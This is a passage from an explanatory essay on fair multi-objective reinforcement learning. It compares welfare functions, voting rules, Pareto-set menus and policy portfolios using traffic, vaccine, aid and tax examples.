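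Fan and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling rewards in a simulation where a system gathers gold, gems and swords, with a separate reward for each. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, the system trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems. The system trained on Nash welfare kept gathering roughly the same mix.

Nash welfare therefore works without a common unit, but it needs a meaningful zero. This is awkward for traffic rewards, which are usually negative. At Röpke's junction, the returns were −23.3 and −20.4 when the longer queue got the green light, and −19.0 and −130.0 when the north–south light stayed green. The products are 475 and 2,470, so a system that maximised the product would keep east–west drivers at a permanent red. A designer can avoid this by measuring each road's improvement over a baseline, such as the present signals, but the choice of baseline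 then affects the result, just as adding 10 did.

The choice of groups also affects which option has the highest average. Suppose the city divides pedestrians into children and adults, and both groups have the same scores pedestrians had before. A now averages 4, B averages 4.25 and C averages 4, so B replaces A as the highest although nobody's outcome has changed. Splitting a group whose members have different needs is usually sensible, but it also gives those people more weight in the average. Weighting each group by the number of people in it prevents this.

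Economists call this difficulty the problem of *interpersonal comparison of utility*. If the scores are survey ratings, nobody can check whether a pedestrian's 4 means the same as a driver's 4. If they are minutes, they can be compared directly, but a minute in a warm car may matter less than a minute in the rain with a small child. Weighted sums, the Gini function and the worst-off rule all assume some way of comparing people's scores, even when the designer hasn't stated one.

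Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, offer an argument for Nash welfare that avoids common units. They propose four axioms and prove that only Nash welfare, or a formula that ranks options identically, satisfies them all. Three are fairly mild:

- A learned policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must score higher.
- Relabelling the groups must not matter.
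- Between a better and a worse learned policy there must be a mixture that matches any score in between.

The fourth axiom, the most important, requires any comparison of two learned policies to depend only on the ratio of each group's returns under the two policies. The generalised Gini function fails this axiom, and the worst-off rule fails both the fourth and the first.

Accepting the fourth axiom means accepting much of Nash welfare. Under the axiom, raising the pedestrians' score from 1 to 2 exactly makes up for cutting the drivers' score from 10 to 5. Someone who believes the scores are comparable minutes might well object to taking five minutes from drivers to give pedestrians one. The axiom suits cases where the units are arbitrary, but a city with good data on minutes seems to have little reason to adopt it.

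### Compromises that no weights can reach

Changing the weights cannot always produce a compromise. Suppose two groups share a junction and the available learned policies give them (10, 1), (5, 5) or (1, 10). If the first group has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, the weighted sums are

$$1+9w,\qquad 5,\qquad 10-9w.$$

At $w=0.5$ the two extremes both score 5.5. A larger $w$ raises the first, and a smaller $w$ raises the third, so one of the extremes always scores at least 5.5. No weights select (5, 5), although it is Pareto-optimal.

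On a graph, (5, 5) lies just below the straight line between the two extremes. Hayes and colleagues use the term *convex hull* for the set of learned policies that some weighted sum can select. The Pareto set often contains other policies, which no adjustment of the weights can reach. At some point, a small change in the weights will switch the system from favouring one group to favouring the other.

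Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company that raises the weights for neglected neighbourhoods, then finds it has started neglecting different ones. They also simulated a taxi that serves several routes and can carry one passenger at a time. None of the weights in the grid they searched led the taxi to serve every route. The weighted sum produced the most trips in total, mostly on the shortest route. A system trained to maximise Nash welfare produced the second-most trips and also served the harder routes.

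### Fair on average or fair in every run

Tossing a coin seems to fix the problem with the weighted sum. If the city tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between (10, 1) and (1, 10), each group gets 5.5 on average, more than the 5 it gets from the compromise.

Whether the coin toss is fairer depends on when the city applies its welfare function. If it takes the lower of the two groups' expected returns, the coin toss scores 5.5 and beats the compromise, which scores 5. If it takes the lower return on each day and then averages over days, the coin toss scores only 1, because one group gets 1 every day, while the compromise still scores 5.

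The two orders have names. Turning a list of returns into one number is called scalarising it, so the first is *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and the second is *expected scalarised returns* (ESR):

$$\text{SER}=W\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf G]\big),\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb E\big[W(\mathbf G)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf G$ is the list of returns from one run. For a weighted sum, ESR and SER are equal. For Nash welfare, the worst-off rule and the generalised Gini function, ESR is never higher than SER, and the gap grows when different groups lose in different runs. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one learned policy has 50% more expected return on both objectives than another, but its combined score is zero in every run.

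Hayes and colleagues recommend SER when people experience many runs and care about the total, such as a commuter whose employer lets early days make up for late ones. They recommend ESR when a person gets only one run, such as a patient choosing a treatment.

Researchers disagree about which order should be the default. Fan and colleagues choose ESR because SER can approve a learned policy that is unfair in every run. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that ESR cannot guarantee fairness because it averages a non-linear welfare function over runs. Non-linearity explains why the two orders give different answers, but it doesn't show which is right.

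A better argument against ESR is that it can fail to penalise a policy for making the same group lose every time. Suppose one learned policy gives (4, 6) every day, and another tosses a coin each day to choose between (4, 6) and (6, 4). The lower return is always 4, so the worst-off rule under ESR scores both policies 4, even though people on the first road would surely notice the difference. Under SER, the first policy scores 4 and the second scores 5.

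Much of the dispute depends on the length of a run. If the same people use the junction every day and the city counts a year of 250 weekdays as one run, chance mostly evens out. The less lucky group then averages about 5.3 a day, which is better than the compromise of (5, 5). It takes around 50 tosses for the coin to beat the compromise by this measure. A visitor who crosses once doesn't get this benefit, and neither does anyone living under an emissions path, because the world will follow only one. A coin toss still gives everybody an equal chance, which has some value, and people do draw lots for things they can't divide, but someone who loses a single draw has no later draws to make up for it.

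The choice also affects how hard it is to compute an answer. When the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves, efficient methods can find the learned policy with the highest Nash welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that the ESR version is much harder. Even in a small environment without randomness, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer unless a widely held assumption about computing is wrong.

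Mandal and Gan study learning in an unknown environment, using expected returns. They measure *regret*, the total shortfall from the best learned policy during training. Regret grows exponentially with the number of groups for Nash welfare, but not for the worst-off rule or the Gini function. Much of that difference is another effect of units, because they use the raw product of returns, which can be as large as $H^n$ for $n$ groups with returns of up to $H$. After dividing each upper bound on regret by the largest possible value of its objective, the bound for Nash welfare is only $n$ times larger than the others.

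### Remembering past treatment

Taking turns is better than tossing a coin. If the city alternates daily between (10, 1) and (1, 10), both groups average 5.5 and are even after every second day. With a coin, the less lucky group's expected average over two days is 3.25. But taking turns requires a record of whose turn it is. An ordinary learned policy responds only to the current state, so it can't distinguish between two mornings with identical queues.

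Fan and colleagues show how much remembering past rewards can matter. In their example with three groups, one group chosen at random first gets a point. The controller then gives one point each to two of the groups. If it remembers which group got the first point, it can leave that group out, so every group ends with one point and Nash welfare is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right group only a third of the time. Otherwise some group ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so expected Nash welfare is ⅓. With $n$ groups it would be $1/n$.

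*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives a similar example, using a generalised Gini function that weights the lower return by 0.8 and the higher one by 0.2. Two groups have returns of 10 and 0 so far, and the controller can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future returns count, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. If past returns also count, adding (5, 5) gives totals of (15, 5), which score 7, while adding (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which scores 10.

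The usual solution is to add each group's running total to the state, so the controller sees the queues and who has lost out so far. Someone must also decide when to check the totals. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, one country gets 20,000 a month for two months, then the other gets the same. In the second, each gets 10,000 a month. Either way, each country ends with 40,000, so a check at the end finds no difference between the plans, but a monthly check shows that under the first plan one country waits while the other vaccinates. They note that COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for countries to progress at the same rate and used past deliveries to decide the next ones.

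Running totals create a practical problem because they keep growing, and a learning system has to gain experience across all their possible values. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the past fade:

$$Z_i^{t}=\gamma_p Z_i^{t-1}+u_i^{t}$$

Here $u_i^t$ is what group $i$ receives at step $t$, $Z_i^t$ is its remembered total, and $\gamma_p$ is a discount factor for the past. If each group receives between 0 and 1 per step and the controller rounds the totals to whole numbers, three groups with full memory have about a billion possible combinations of totals after 1,000 steps. With $\gamma_p=0.9$, no total can exceed 10 however long the system runs, so there are about a thousand combinations. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, learning with full memory failed as runs got longer, while learning with a fading memory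 still found fair policies.

Fading also helps with newcomers. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is alone for ten steps and collects everything, and then Bob arrives. With full memory, the system favours Bob until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. Residents of a new housing estate beside an old junction would be in Bob's position. But fading also shrinks the weight of real mistreatment. At $\gamma_p=0.9$, a loss from 50 steps ago counts for about half a percent of its original size. The choice of $\gamma_p$ therefore determines how long a group's past losses count, and an engineer might easily make it only to speed up training.

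### Voting over learned policies

Voting uses only each group's order of preference, whereas the formulas so far use the size of each group's return. Under the *Borda count*, each group gives an option one point for every option it likes less. Drivers rank A above B above C, pedestrians rank them in reverse order, and bus passengers put B first with the other two tied. B gets 4 points, while A and C get 2 each. Doubling pedestrians' returns or adding 10 to them would not change these points.

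Counting this way is impossible when the options are all the learned policies a system could follow. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) solves this by replacing counts with volumes. It describes each learned policy by the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1, and the time spent in each state must match how often the system enters it. All the lists of shares that meet these conditions form a solid with flat faces, the *occupancy polytope*, and each point in it represents a learned policy.

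A stakeholder's average return is the sum of each of these shares multiplied by the stakeholder's reward for it. The learned policies that give the stakeholder a lower return than a given one therefore all lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The fraction of the solid's volume on that side is the stakeholder's ranking of the given learned policy.

Suppose a city sends lorries down one of three streets at a time, and a learned policy sets only the share of time each street gets. The possible splits form a triangle. Residents of each street want as few lorries there as possible, so they prefer an equal split to any split that gives their own street more than a third of the time. Those worse splits form a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long, which covers 4/9 of the area. Each group therefore ranks the equal split above about 44% of the alternatives.

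The team adapts several voting and fairness rules to these volumes:

- The Borda count adds up the stakeholders' rankings and selects the learned policy with the highest total.
- Approval voting sets a threshold, such as 90%, and selects the learned policy that the most stakeholders rank above that share of the alternatives.
- The *proportional veto core* gives any group of stakeholders a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 60% of the stakeholders can block a learned policy if there is a set of alternatives with more than 40% of the volume that all its members prefer. To find an unblocked option, the method lets each of $n$ stakeholders in turn cut away roughly $1/n$ of the volume, starting with what they like least.
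- *Quantile fairness* looks for the learned policy whose lowest ranking by any stakeholder is as high as possible.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia prove that there is always a learned policy that every stakeholder ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives. The three streets are the worst case for a choice of three actions, where the figure is 44%. It falls towards 37% as streets are added. Many problems allow much better results than this modest guarantee, and the method searches for the best one available.

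They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at each step. An unvisited warehouse may become risky and then have an incident, and each stakeholder cares about particular warehouses. The table gives averages over ten simulated cases. A lower Gini coefficient means more equal returns, and higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash, 10 stakeholders |
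|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Quantile fairness gave the most equal results, and the Borda count came close with five stakeholders. But the comparison put the sum and worst-off rules at a disadvantage. The team multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor, from 0.25 up to the number of stakeholders, and ran those two rules on the mismatched scales. It then judged every rule on returns rescaled to run from 0 for a stakeholder's worst outcome to 1 for the best. The experiment shows that mismatched units do serious damage, but it didn't compare voting with a worst-off rule applied to the rescaled returns, which would have been more informative.

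The computation is manageable at this size. Five warehouses with three conditions each make 243 states. With six actions, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ learned policies, even excluding those that choose actions at random, which is too many to rank one by one. The team estimated the volumes from 500,000 random learned policies, which took under two hours per case on 20 parallel processes. Each voting rule then took less than ten minutes.

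Some voting rules are, in theory, much harder to compute than others. Finding the learned policy that is the outright favourite of the most stakeholders is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and even a rough approximation is hard. Approval voting is also NP-hard at thresholds above 7/8 but easy at thresholds below 37%, where a learned policy that everyone approves always exists. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia say that going beyond thousands of stakeholders, states or actions will need better algorithms. The Elgin Street controller already exceeds that scale, with millions of joint actions.

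### Whether strength of preference should count

The case for using only rankings is strongest when a designer infers rewards from behaviour. Someone who acts to maximise a reward would act the same way if the reward were twice as large, so watching them can reveal their order of preference but not the scale of their rewards. Rankings also remove the simplest kind of exaggeration, in which a group reports all its scores ten times too high and gets ten times the influence under a weighted sum. With rankings, a group can still gain by misreporting its order of preference. A well-known theorem shows that this is possible under practically every voting rule with three or more options, and Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia expect the same of their rules.

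The argument against rankings is that they ignore the size of a loss, which is sometimes what matters. Suppose option X saves drivers and bus passengers 5.1 minutes each and pedestrians 1 minute, while option Y saves drivers and bus passengers 5 minutes each and pedestrians 9. X wins the vote because two of the three groups prefer it, even though it saves those two groups only six seconds more than Y and saves pedestrians eight minutes less. When outcomes are measured in minutes or injuries, the groups already share a unit, and discarding it is hard to justify. Rankings make more sense for survey ratings and inferred rewards, which have no shared unit.

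A compromise is to rescale each group's returns so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the first example, the totals are then 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and neither doubling pedestrians' scores nor adding 10 to them changes those totals. Rescaling keeps some information about strength of preference, since an option close to a group's best scores close to 1. But it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for every group, so a group that barely cares counts as much as one whose safety is at stake.

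Volumes depend on how the engineer lists the actions. Suppose the first of the three streets has two lanes, and the engineer enters each lane as a separate action although residents don't care which lane the lorries use. The possible splits now tend to send more lorries down that street, so its residents rank any given share more favourably than before. The quantile rule then raises the street's share of the lorries from 33% to about 53%.

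## Giving decision-makers several learned policies to choose from

A city that uses a welfare function or a voting rule has to commit to it before anyone sees the results. It could instead train several policies, work out what each one does for each group, and then choose. The junction in the previous section had three options, with scores for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians of (10, 4, 1) under A, (6, 5, 3) under B and (4, 4, 4) under C. An official with no opinion on Nash welfare may still have a firm opinion on whether drivers should give up 4 points so that pedestrians gain 2.

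Choosing a policy after training also helps when priorities shift. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the preferred trade-off is typically unpredictable and can change over time. A city with several learned policies could switch between them without retraining. Hayes and colleagues add the step of designing a way for the user to pick a policy, which engineers could easily overlook.

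### Approximating the Pareto set

The most direct way to approximate a Pareto set is to choose many sets of weights, train a learned policy on each weighted sum, record every group's return, and discard any learned policy that another dominates. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) does this for officials choosing disease-control measures. It solves the problem for a representative set of weights and then simulates the results, so officials see a range of likely costs beside each option.

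The number of training runs climbs quickly with the number of groups. If weights move in steps of 0.1 and must add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two groups, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 352,716 for twelve. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids a separate run for each combination by using a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a set of weights and outputs the parameters of a matching policy. Röpke describes a common shortcut of feeding the weights into the policy network along with the state and varying them during training, often at random. Afterwards the engineer can enter any weights and get a learned policy for them without another run.

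Such a network still needs training on the priorities people will ask for. One group always gets at least half of the weight when there are only two, but with twelve groups and uniformly random weights, this happens in about 0.6% of draws. The network therefore gets little training in strongly favouring any one group.

Weighted sums also miss compromises such as (5, 5) when the other options are (10, 1) and (1, 10). Röpke's own method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, can find them. It first trains for each group alone, which gives the two extremes. It then sets a minimum for each group, here 1 and 1, searches for a learned policy that beats both, and finds (5, 5). It can now ignore anything worse than (5, 5) for both groups, and anything better for both, because the search would have found it. It repeats the search in the remaining gaps. When a search fails, the method rules out everything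 above the minimums it used, and it stops when every gap is smaller than a tolerance the user sets. Röpke proves that the number of searches stays manageable for a fixed number of objectives, but each search requires a separate training run.

Someone has to read through the Pareto set, however much computing power is available to produce it. As the number of groups grows, one option rarely dominates another, so more options stay in the set. If two options have independent random scores, one dominates the other half the time with two groups, but only once in 2,048 times with twelve.

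Even small problems can leave decision-makers with many policies to choose from. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), whose test cases include hiring, produced more than 30 learned policies per training run and highlighted ten in its charts. Kim and colleagues also object that the policies in a Pareto set don't correspond to any particular view of welfare, so officials get no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs.

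### Building a portfolio

Kim and colleagues propose a shorter list of learned policies, called a *portfolio*. It is built around the p-means, a family of welfare functions that runs from counting only the worst-off stakeholder to taking the plain average, as p rises from minus infinity to 1. For every p in that range, at least one policy in the portfolio must score at least α times the best achievable score. With α = 0.9, an official who favours any of these welfare functions can find a policy that scores within 10% of the best.

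The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start at a very low p, given by $p_0=-\ln N/\ln(1/\alpha)$ for $N$ groups. At this point the p-mean is at most 1/α times the lowest score, so the best learned policy here is also good enough for every lower p.
2. Find the best learned policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Find how far p can rise with that learned policy still certain to stay within the factor α of the best. The algorithm tries p = 1 first and then keeps halving the interval. Each trial needs the best achievable score at another p, which means another optimisation.
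4. Jump to the p found in step 3 and repeat, stopping once the latest learned policy covers everything up to p = 1.

One comparison in step 3 can check the current learned policy for a whole interval of p values, because a p-mean never falls as p rises. If the policy's score at the lower end is at least α times the best score at the upper end, then its score at every p in between is also at least α times the best score for that p.

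At the junction, with α = 0.9, the search starts at p ≈ −10.4, where C is best. C scores 4 at every p, which is less than 90% of A's average of 5, so C can't cover the whole range. Halving the interval leads to p ≈ −0.43, where B is best with 4.40. B's average is 4.67, or 93% of A's, so B covers the rest. The portfolio is B and C, and finding it takes six optimisations.

Kim and colleagues prove that the size of a portfolio is at most proportional to

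$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. Each jump, except perhaps the last, raises the best achievable score by a factor of at least 1/√α. That score can't rise by more than a factor of κ in total, so there is room for only so many jumps. With rewards between 1 and 10 and α = 0.9, their proof allows about 45 learned policies. Raising α to 0.99 makes the limit roughly ten times larger.

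The number of groups doesn't appear in this bound, which is the main advantage over a Pareto set. The number of groups affects only how many optimisations are needed, and only slightly. But the bound requires every reward to be positive, and traffic rewards are usually negative. An engineer could add a constant to make them positive, but adding 10 to the pedestrians' scores changed which option Nash welfare selected.

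### Results for maternal health and disaster aid

Kim and colleagues tested portfolios on data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers in weekly automated voice messages. Health workers can also phone a limited number of people each week, and the learned policy decides whom to call. The test covered 2,100 people over 12 weeks, and people counted as engaged if they listened for more than 30 seconds. In a second, invented case, the policy distributes aid after a natural disaster among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure.

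The table gives each portfolio's worst result across all values of p, as a share of the best achievable score. "Random p" means a portfolio of the same size built from randomly chosen values of p.

| Portfolio size | ARMMAN | ARMMAN, random p | Disaster aid | Disaster aid, random p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.904 | 0.890 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.888 |
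| 5 | 0.994 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.889 |

For ARMMAN, a single learned policy came within 8% of the best whichever p-mean an official favoured, and a portfolio of two came within 2%. Disaster aid needed four policies to do as well. For portfolios of two, choosing values of p at random worked nearly as well as selecting them carefully, so much of the benefit seems to come from optimising for more than one p. Careful selection made more difference for larger disaster-aid portfolios.

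In these results, "best achievable" means the best option in a fixed set. For ARMMAN, the set is 200 learned policies that the team had already trained, one for each of 200 rewards proposed by a system based on a language model. For disaster aid, it is 10,000 options that the team generated without training, from rules such as "lowest income first" and mixtures of them. The figure of 0.982 therefore doesn't show how close the portfolio came to what new training could achieve. If all 200 learned policies served one group badly, the portfolio would too, but it could still score close to 1.

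Choosing from an existing pool also reduces the compute each optimisation needs. The four-policy disaster portfolio took 43 optimisations, which would require a lot of compute if each one meant training from scratch. Kim and colleagues also offer a version that needs less compute and fixes the number of optimisations in advance. It starts with a very low p and p = 1, then repeatedly splits whichever interval looks worst covered. With five optimisations, it reached 0.982 for ARMMAN and 0.921 for disaster aid.

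The guarantee also depends on finding the best learned policy at each step, which reinforcement learning can't ensure. In a taxi simulation with four routes, a portfolio of eight policies reached only 0.87, although α was 0.9. Kim and colleagues think randomness in training is the likely cause.

### One network for every preference

Siddique and colleagues try to make every option on the list fair. As in the shortcut above, they train one network that takes the user's weights and the state as input, but this network chooses actions with the generalised Gini function instead of a weighted sum. A second version also receives each objective's running total, and a third adds randomness to the choice of action.

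They tested these versions on three simulated problems: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. Their methods had the highest Gini welfare scores in all three, which is partly to be expected because the comparison methods were not trained to maximise that score. The third version found about 15, 36 and 51 Pareto-optimal learned policies on average in the three problems, so the lists were still long.

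A user can express less with these weights than with a weighted sum. Each weight applies to a rank rather than a particular objective, so the user can specify how strongly to favour the worst-off but not that abalone matter more than otters. A city could not use them to prioritise the road leading to a hospital. A p-mean portfolio has the same limitation, because p-means treat all groups alike.

Siddique and colleagues also argue that some weighted sum can always select a learned policy that is best under the generalised Gini function, but this holds only if the system may mix learned policies at random. Suppose three policies score (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10) on two objectives. A Gini function that puts a weight of 0.9 on the lower score and 0.1 on the higher gives (5, 5) a value of 5 and the others 1.9, yet no weighted sum selects (5, 5). Choosing between the other two by coin toss would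 beat (5, 5), but only on average. They acknowledge that their method may miss such compromises.

### What the menu leaves out

Someone has to shorten a long list of policies before officials see it, and the method affects what they can choose. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares several measures for doing this. Uniformity picks options that are as far apart as possible. Directed coverage limits how much any omitted option outperforms its nearest substitute on the shortlist, summed over only the objectives where the omitted option does better. In the paper's experiments, each measure produced a distinctly different selection.

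The junction shows how much this can matter. Suppose the official has time to consider only two of the three options:

| Method | Options shown | Option left out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | A and C | B, best for bus passengers |
| Directed coverage | A and B | C, best for pedestrians |
| Portfolio with α = 0.9 | B and C | A, best for drivers |

Each method removes a different group's favourite, and an engineer could defend any of them on technical grounds. Boehmer and Wittmann also prove that under uniformity, improving an option can remove it from the list. If C gave drivers 9 instead of 4 and everyone else the same, it would be much closer to A, so uniformity would now show A and B.

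The value of α has a similar effect. At 0.8 the portfolio contains only C, at 0.9 it contains B and C, and at 0.95 it contains all three. An engineer might pick 0.8 for simplicity, which would leave the official with no choice of policy.

A list can satisfy its guarantee and still hide a large difference for one group. B's average is within 7% of A's, but drivers get 6 instead of 10, and pedestrians get 3 instead of 1. The possible loss to a single group grows with the number of groups. Suppose the option with the best plain average treats twelve groups equally. Another option could reach 98.2% of that average while one group loses 22% and the others lose nothing. With 56 groups, one group could lose everything at the same 98.2%. A table of outcomes by group would show this, and Kim and colleagues report how their ARMMAN portfolio affects people by age and education.

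Similar scores can also come from very different behaviour. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated submarine that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Neighbouring policies in the Pareto set send it to opposite sides of the map, which would matter if one side were another country's waters. The paper's method records 50 runs of each learned policy, summarises the behaviour with a neural network, and flags pairs whose behaviour differs far more than their scores suggest. People still have to judge whether a flagged difference matters. Similarly, two learned policies for a road network might have equal average delay but send lorries past different schools.

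Another weakness is the assumption that more of an objective is always better. People who live beside a reservoir want the water neither too high nor too low, and a method that only maximises or minimises may treat their favourite level as a poor compromise. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested six simplified design problems, some involving several people. Choosing from a Pareto set found the option with the highest combined preference in three of them. It failed in two problems where someone preferred a middling value, and in one where conflicting preferences combined to favour a middling value. An engineer can sometimes fix this by measuring distance from the preferred level, but must first know that people have one.

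A simple safeguard is to list each group's best option first and use the remaining places for compromises. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* does something similar in its charts, which highlight the best learned policy for each objective and then add others that differ most from the rest. With twelve groups, the list could need twelve places before it includes any compromises, but officials would at least see every group's favourite.

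### How officials use such a menu

There is little evidence about what real decision-makers do with these sets of policies. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys many tools for exploring them, including charts and ways of finding patterns in the options. But running studies of officials is harder than building tools, and one of the more useful studies involves water planning instead of reinforcement learning.

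Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019), in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, asked nine staff from six water utilities to choose from sets of plans for an invented utility. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans by repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones, had produced about 1,000 plans in each set. The researchers picked 20 by hand to cover a wide range of performance. In each exercise, the staff had 10 to 15 minutes to choose two plans for further analysis.

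The managers first saw the 20 plans scored on two objectives, then on four. Two managers kept both of their choices, three kept one, and four replaced both. Those who changed their choices tended to balance them, for example by picking one "middle of the road" plan and then a second that did well on one objective and perhaps badly on another.

This is weak support for the worry that officials will default to the middle option. The managers could choose two plans, so they could pick a safe one and a bolder one, and their choices had no real consequences. An official who must pick one real plan and defend it in public may well find the middle more attractive. Which option is in the middle also depends on who draws up the list. Biswas and colleagues label three of their climate results "Climate", "Economic" and "Compromise", but their "Climate" option doesn't have the lowest temperature. They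 chose a slightly warmer option because it brought much more economic output. That may be sensible, but someone who sees only the three labels won't know that a stronger climate option exists.

Letting officials ask for further options would reduce their dependence on whoever made the list. *ParetoChat* (2026) lets users do this by talking to a language model. In one trial, the user first asked for a balanced delivery plan, then looked at the extremes for delivery delay and pickup time, and finally moved between the options in the middle. However, the system can't combine the wishes of several people and doesn't systematically look for concerns that the objectives omit. It also leaves open many questions about how people behave when using such tools, including some that researchers raised in 1997.

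Smith and colleagues found that the managers' preferences moved further apart as they received more information about trade-offs. All nine managers worked in the same profession and region, so groups with opposing interests would probably diverge even more. If a city shows several officials the same set of policies, they will probably choose differently, and the city will still need a rule for deciding whose choice to follow.

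## Training a tax policy when taxpayers adapt to it

A menu of learned policies is useful only if the outcomes listed for each option are accurate, and those outcomes depend on how people behave. An engineer designing traffic signals can usually take the number of cars as given. The outcomes of a tax policy are harder to predict because people may work fewer hours, earn their money in a different year or charge different prices once a new tax schedule takes effect.

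### Why past behaviour is a poor guide

Suppose a worker earns 10 coins an hour and finds working $l$ hours as unpleasant as losing $l^2/2$ coins. Under a flat tax at rate $t$, the worker keeps $10(1-t)$ coins an hour. Working longer stops being worth the effort after $10(1-t)$ hours, so the worker works fewer hours when the tax rate is higher.

| Tax rate | Hours worked | Income | Tax paid | Forecast if income stayed at 90 |
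|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 80% | 2 | 20 | 16 | 72 |

The last column shows what a government would predict if it had records only from years with a 10% tax and assumed that income would not change. The government would expect the 80% tax to raise the most money, but the 50% tax actually raises the most.

The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this objection in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Patterns in past data partly reflect how people responded to the rules of the time, so a forecast based on those patterns may fail when the rules change.

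One answer is to measure the response itself. The *elasticity* of income is the percentage by which income rises when the share of each extra coin that people keep rises by 1%. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula that uses elasticity to find the best marginal tax rate, meaning the rate on the next coin earned, at each income $z$:

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

Here $e(z)$ is the elasticity. $G(z)$ is the welfare value of an extra coin for people who earn more than $z$, relative to one for the average person. $a(z)$ is large when many people earn about $z$ and few earn more. Everyone who earns more than $z$ pays the rate at $z$, but that rate mainly discourages people who earn close to $z$ from earning more. The formula therefore gives a high rate at $z$ when few people earn about $z$ and many earn more.

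$a$ is 1 for a flat tax, and $G$ is 0 for a government that wants only revenue. The worker in the table has an elasticity of 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, which matches the table.

### Workers and a government that learn together

Saez's formula takes the elasticity as an input. In a simulated economy where workers learn, their response to taxes comes from their training instead. *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced this approach, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) tested it more fully in a second paper of the same name.

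Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade these materials for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which never changes. Every action takes effort. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each.

A worker with $C$ coins after tax, who has spent $L$ units of effort so far, has the utility

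$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. The worker's reward at each step is the change in this number.

The planner, which represents the government, sets the marginal rates for seven income brackets at the start of each tax year. Each rate can be from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The brackets are fixed, everyone faces the same schedule, and the planner shares the revenue equally among the workers. It observes incomes, holdings and market prices, but not workers' skill.

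Each side changes the other's problem. A new tax rate changes the reward that a worker gets for building the same house, and a change in the workers' behaviour changes the welfare that the planner gets from the same rates. If $b(\tau)$ is how workers behave once they have adapted to the schedule $\tau$, and $W$ is the welfare function, the planner is looking for

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau}\;W\big(\tau,\,b(\tau)\big).$$

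The government in the table treated $b$ as a constant. Here the planner must learn how $b$ varies while the workers are still working out what $b$ should be. Economists call this kind of problem a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and followers respond, and computer scientists call the training *two-level learning*.

Zheng and colleagues' workers learned to specialise without being programmed to. Those with little building skill gathered materials and sold them, while the most skilled bought materials and built.

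### Two ways to score the economy

The team trained planners for two objectives. The first is a sum of the workers' utilities, each weighted in inverse proportion to the worker's coins, so a worker with a quarter of another's coins counts four times as much. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a classical utilitarian would count everyone equally.

The second multiplies equality by productivity:

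$$W=\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right)\times\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i$$

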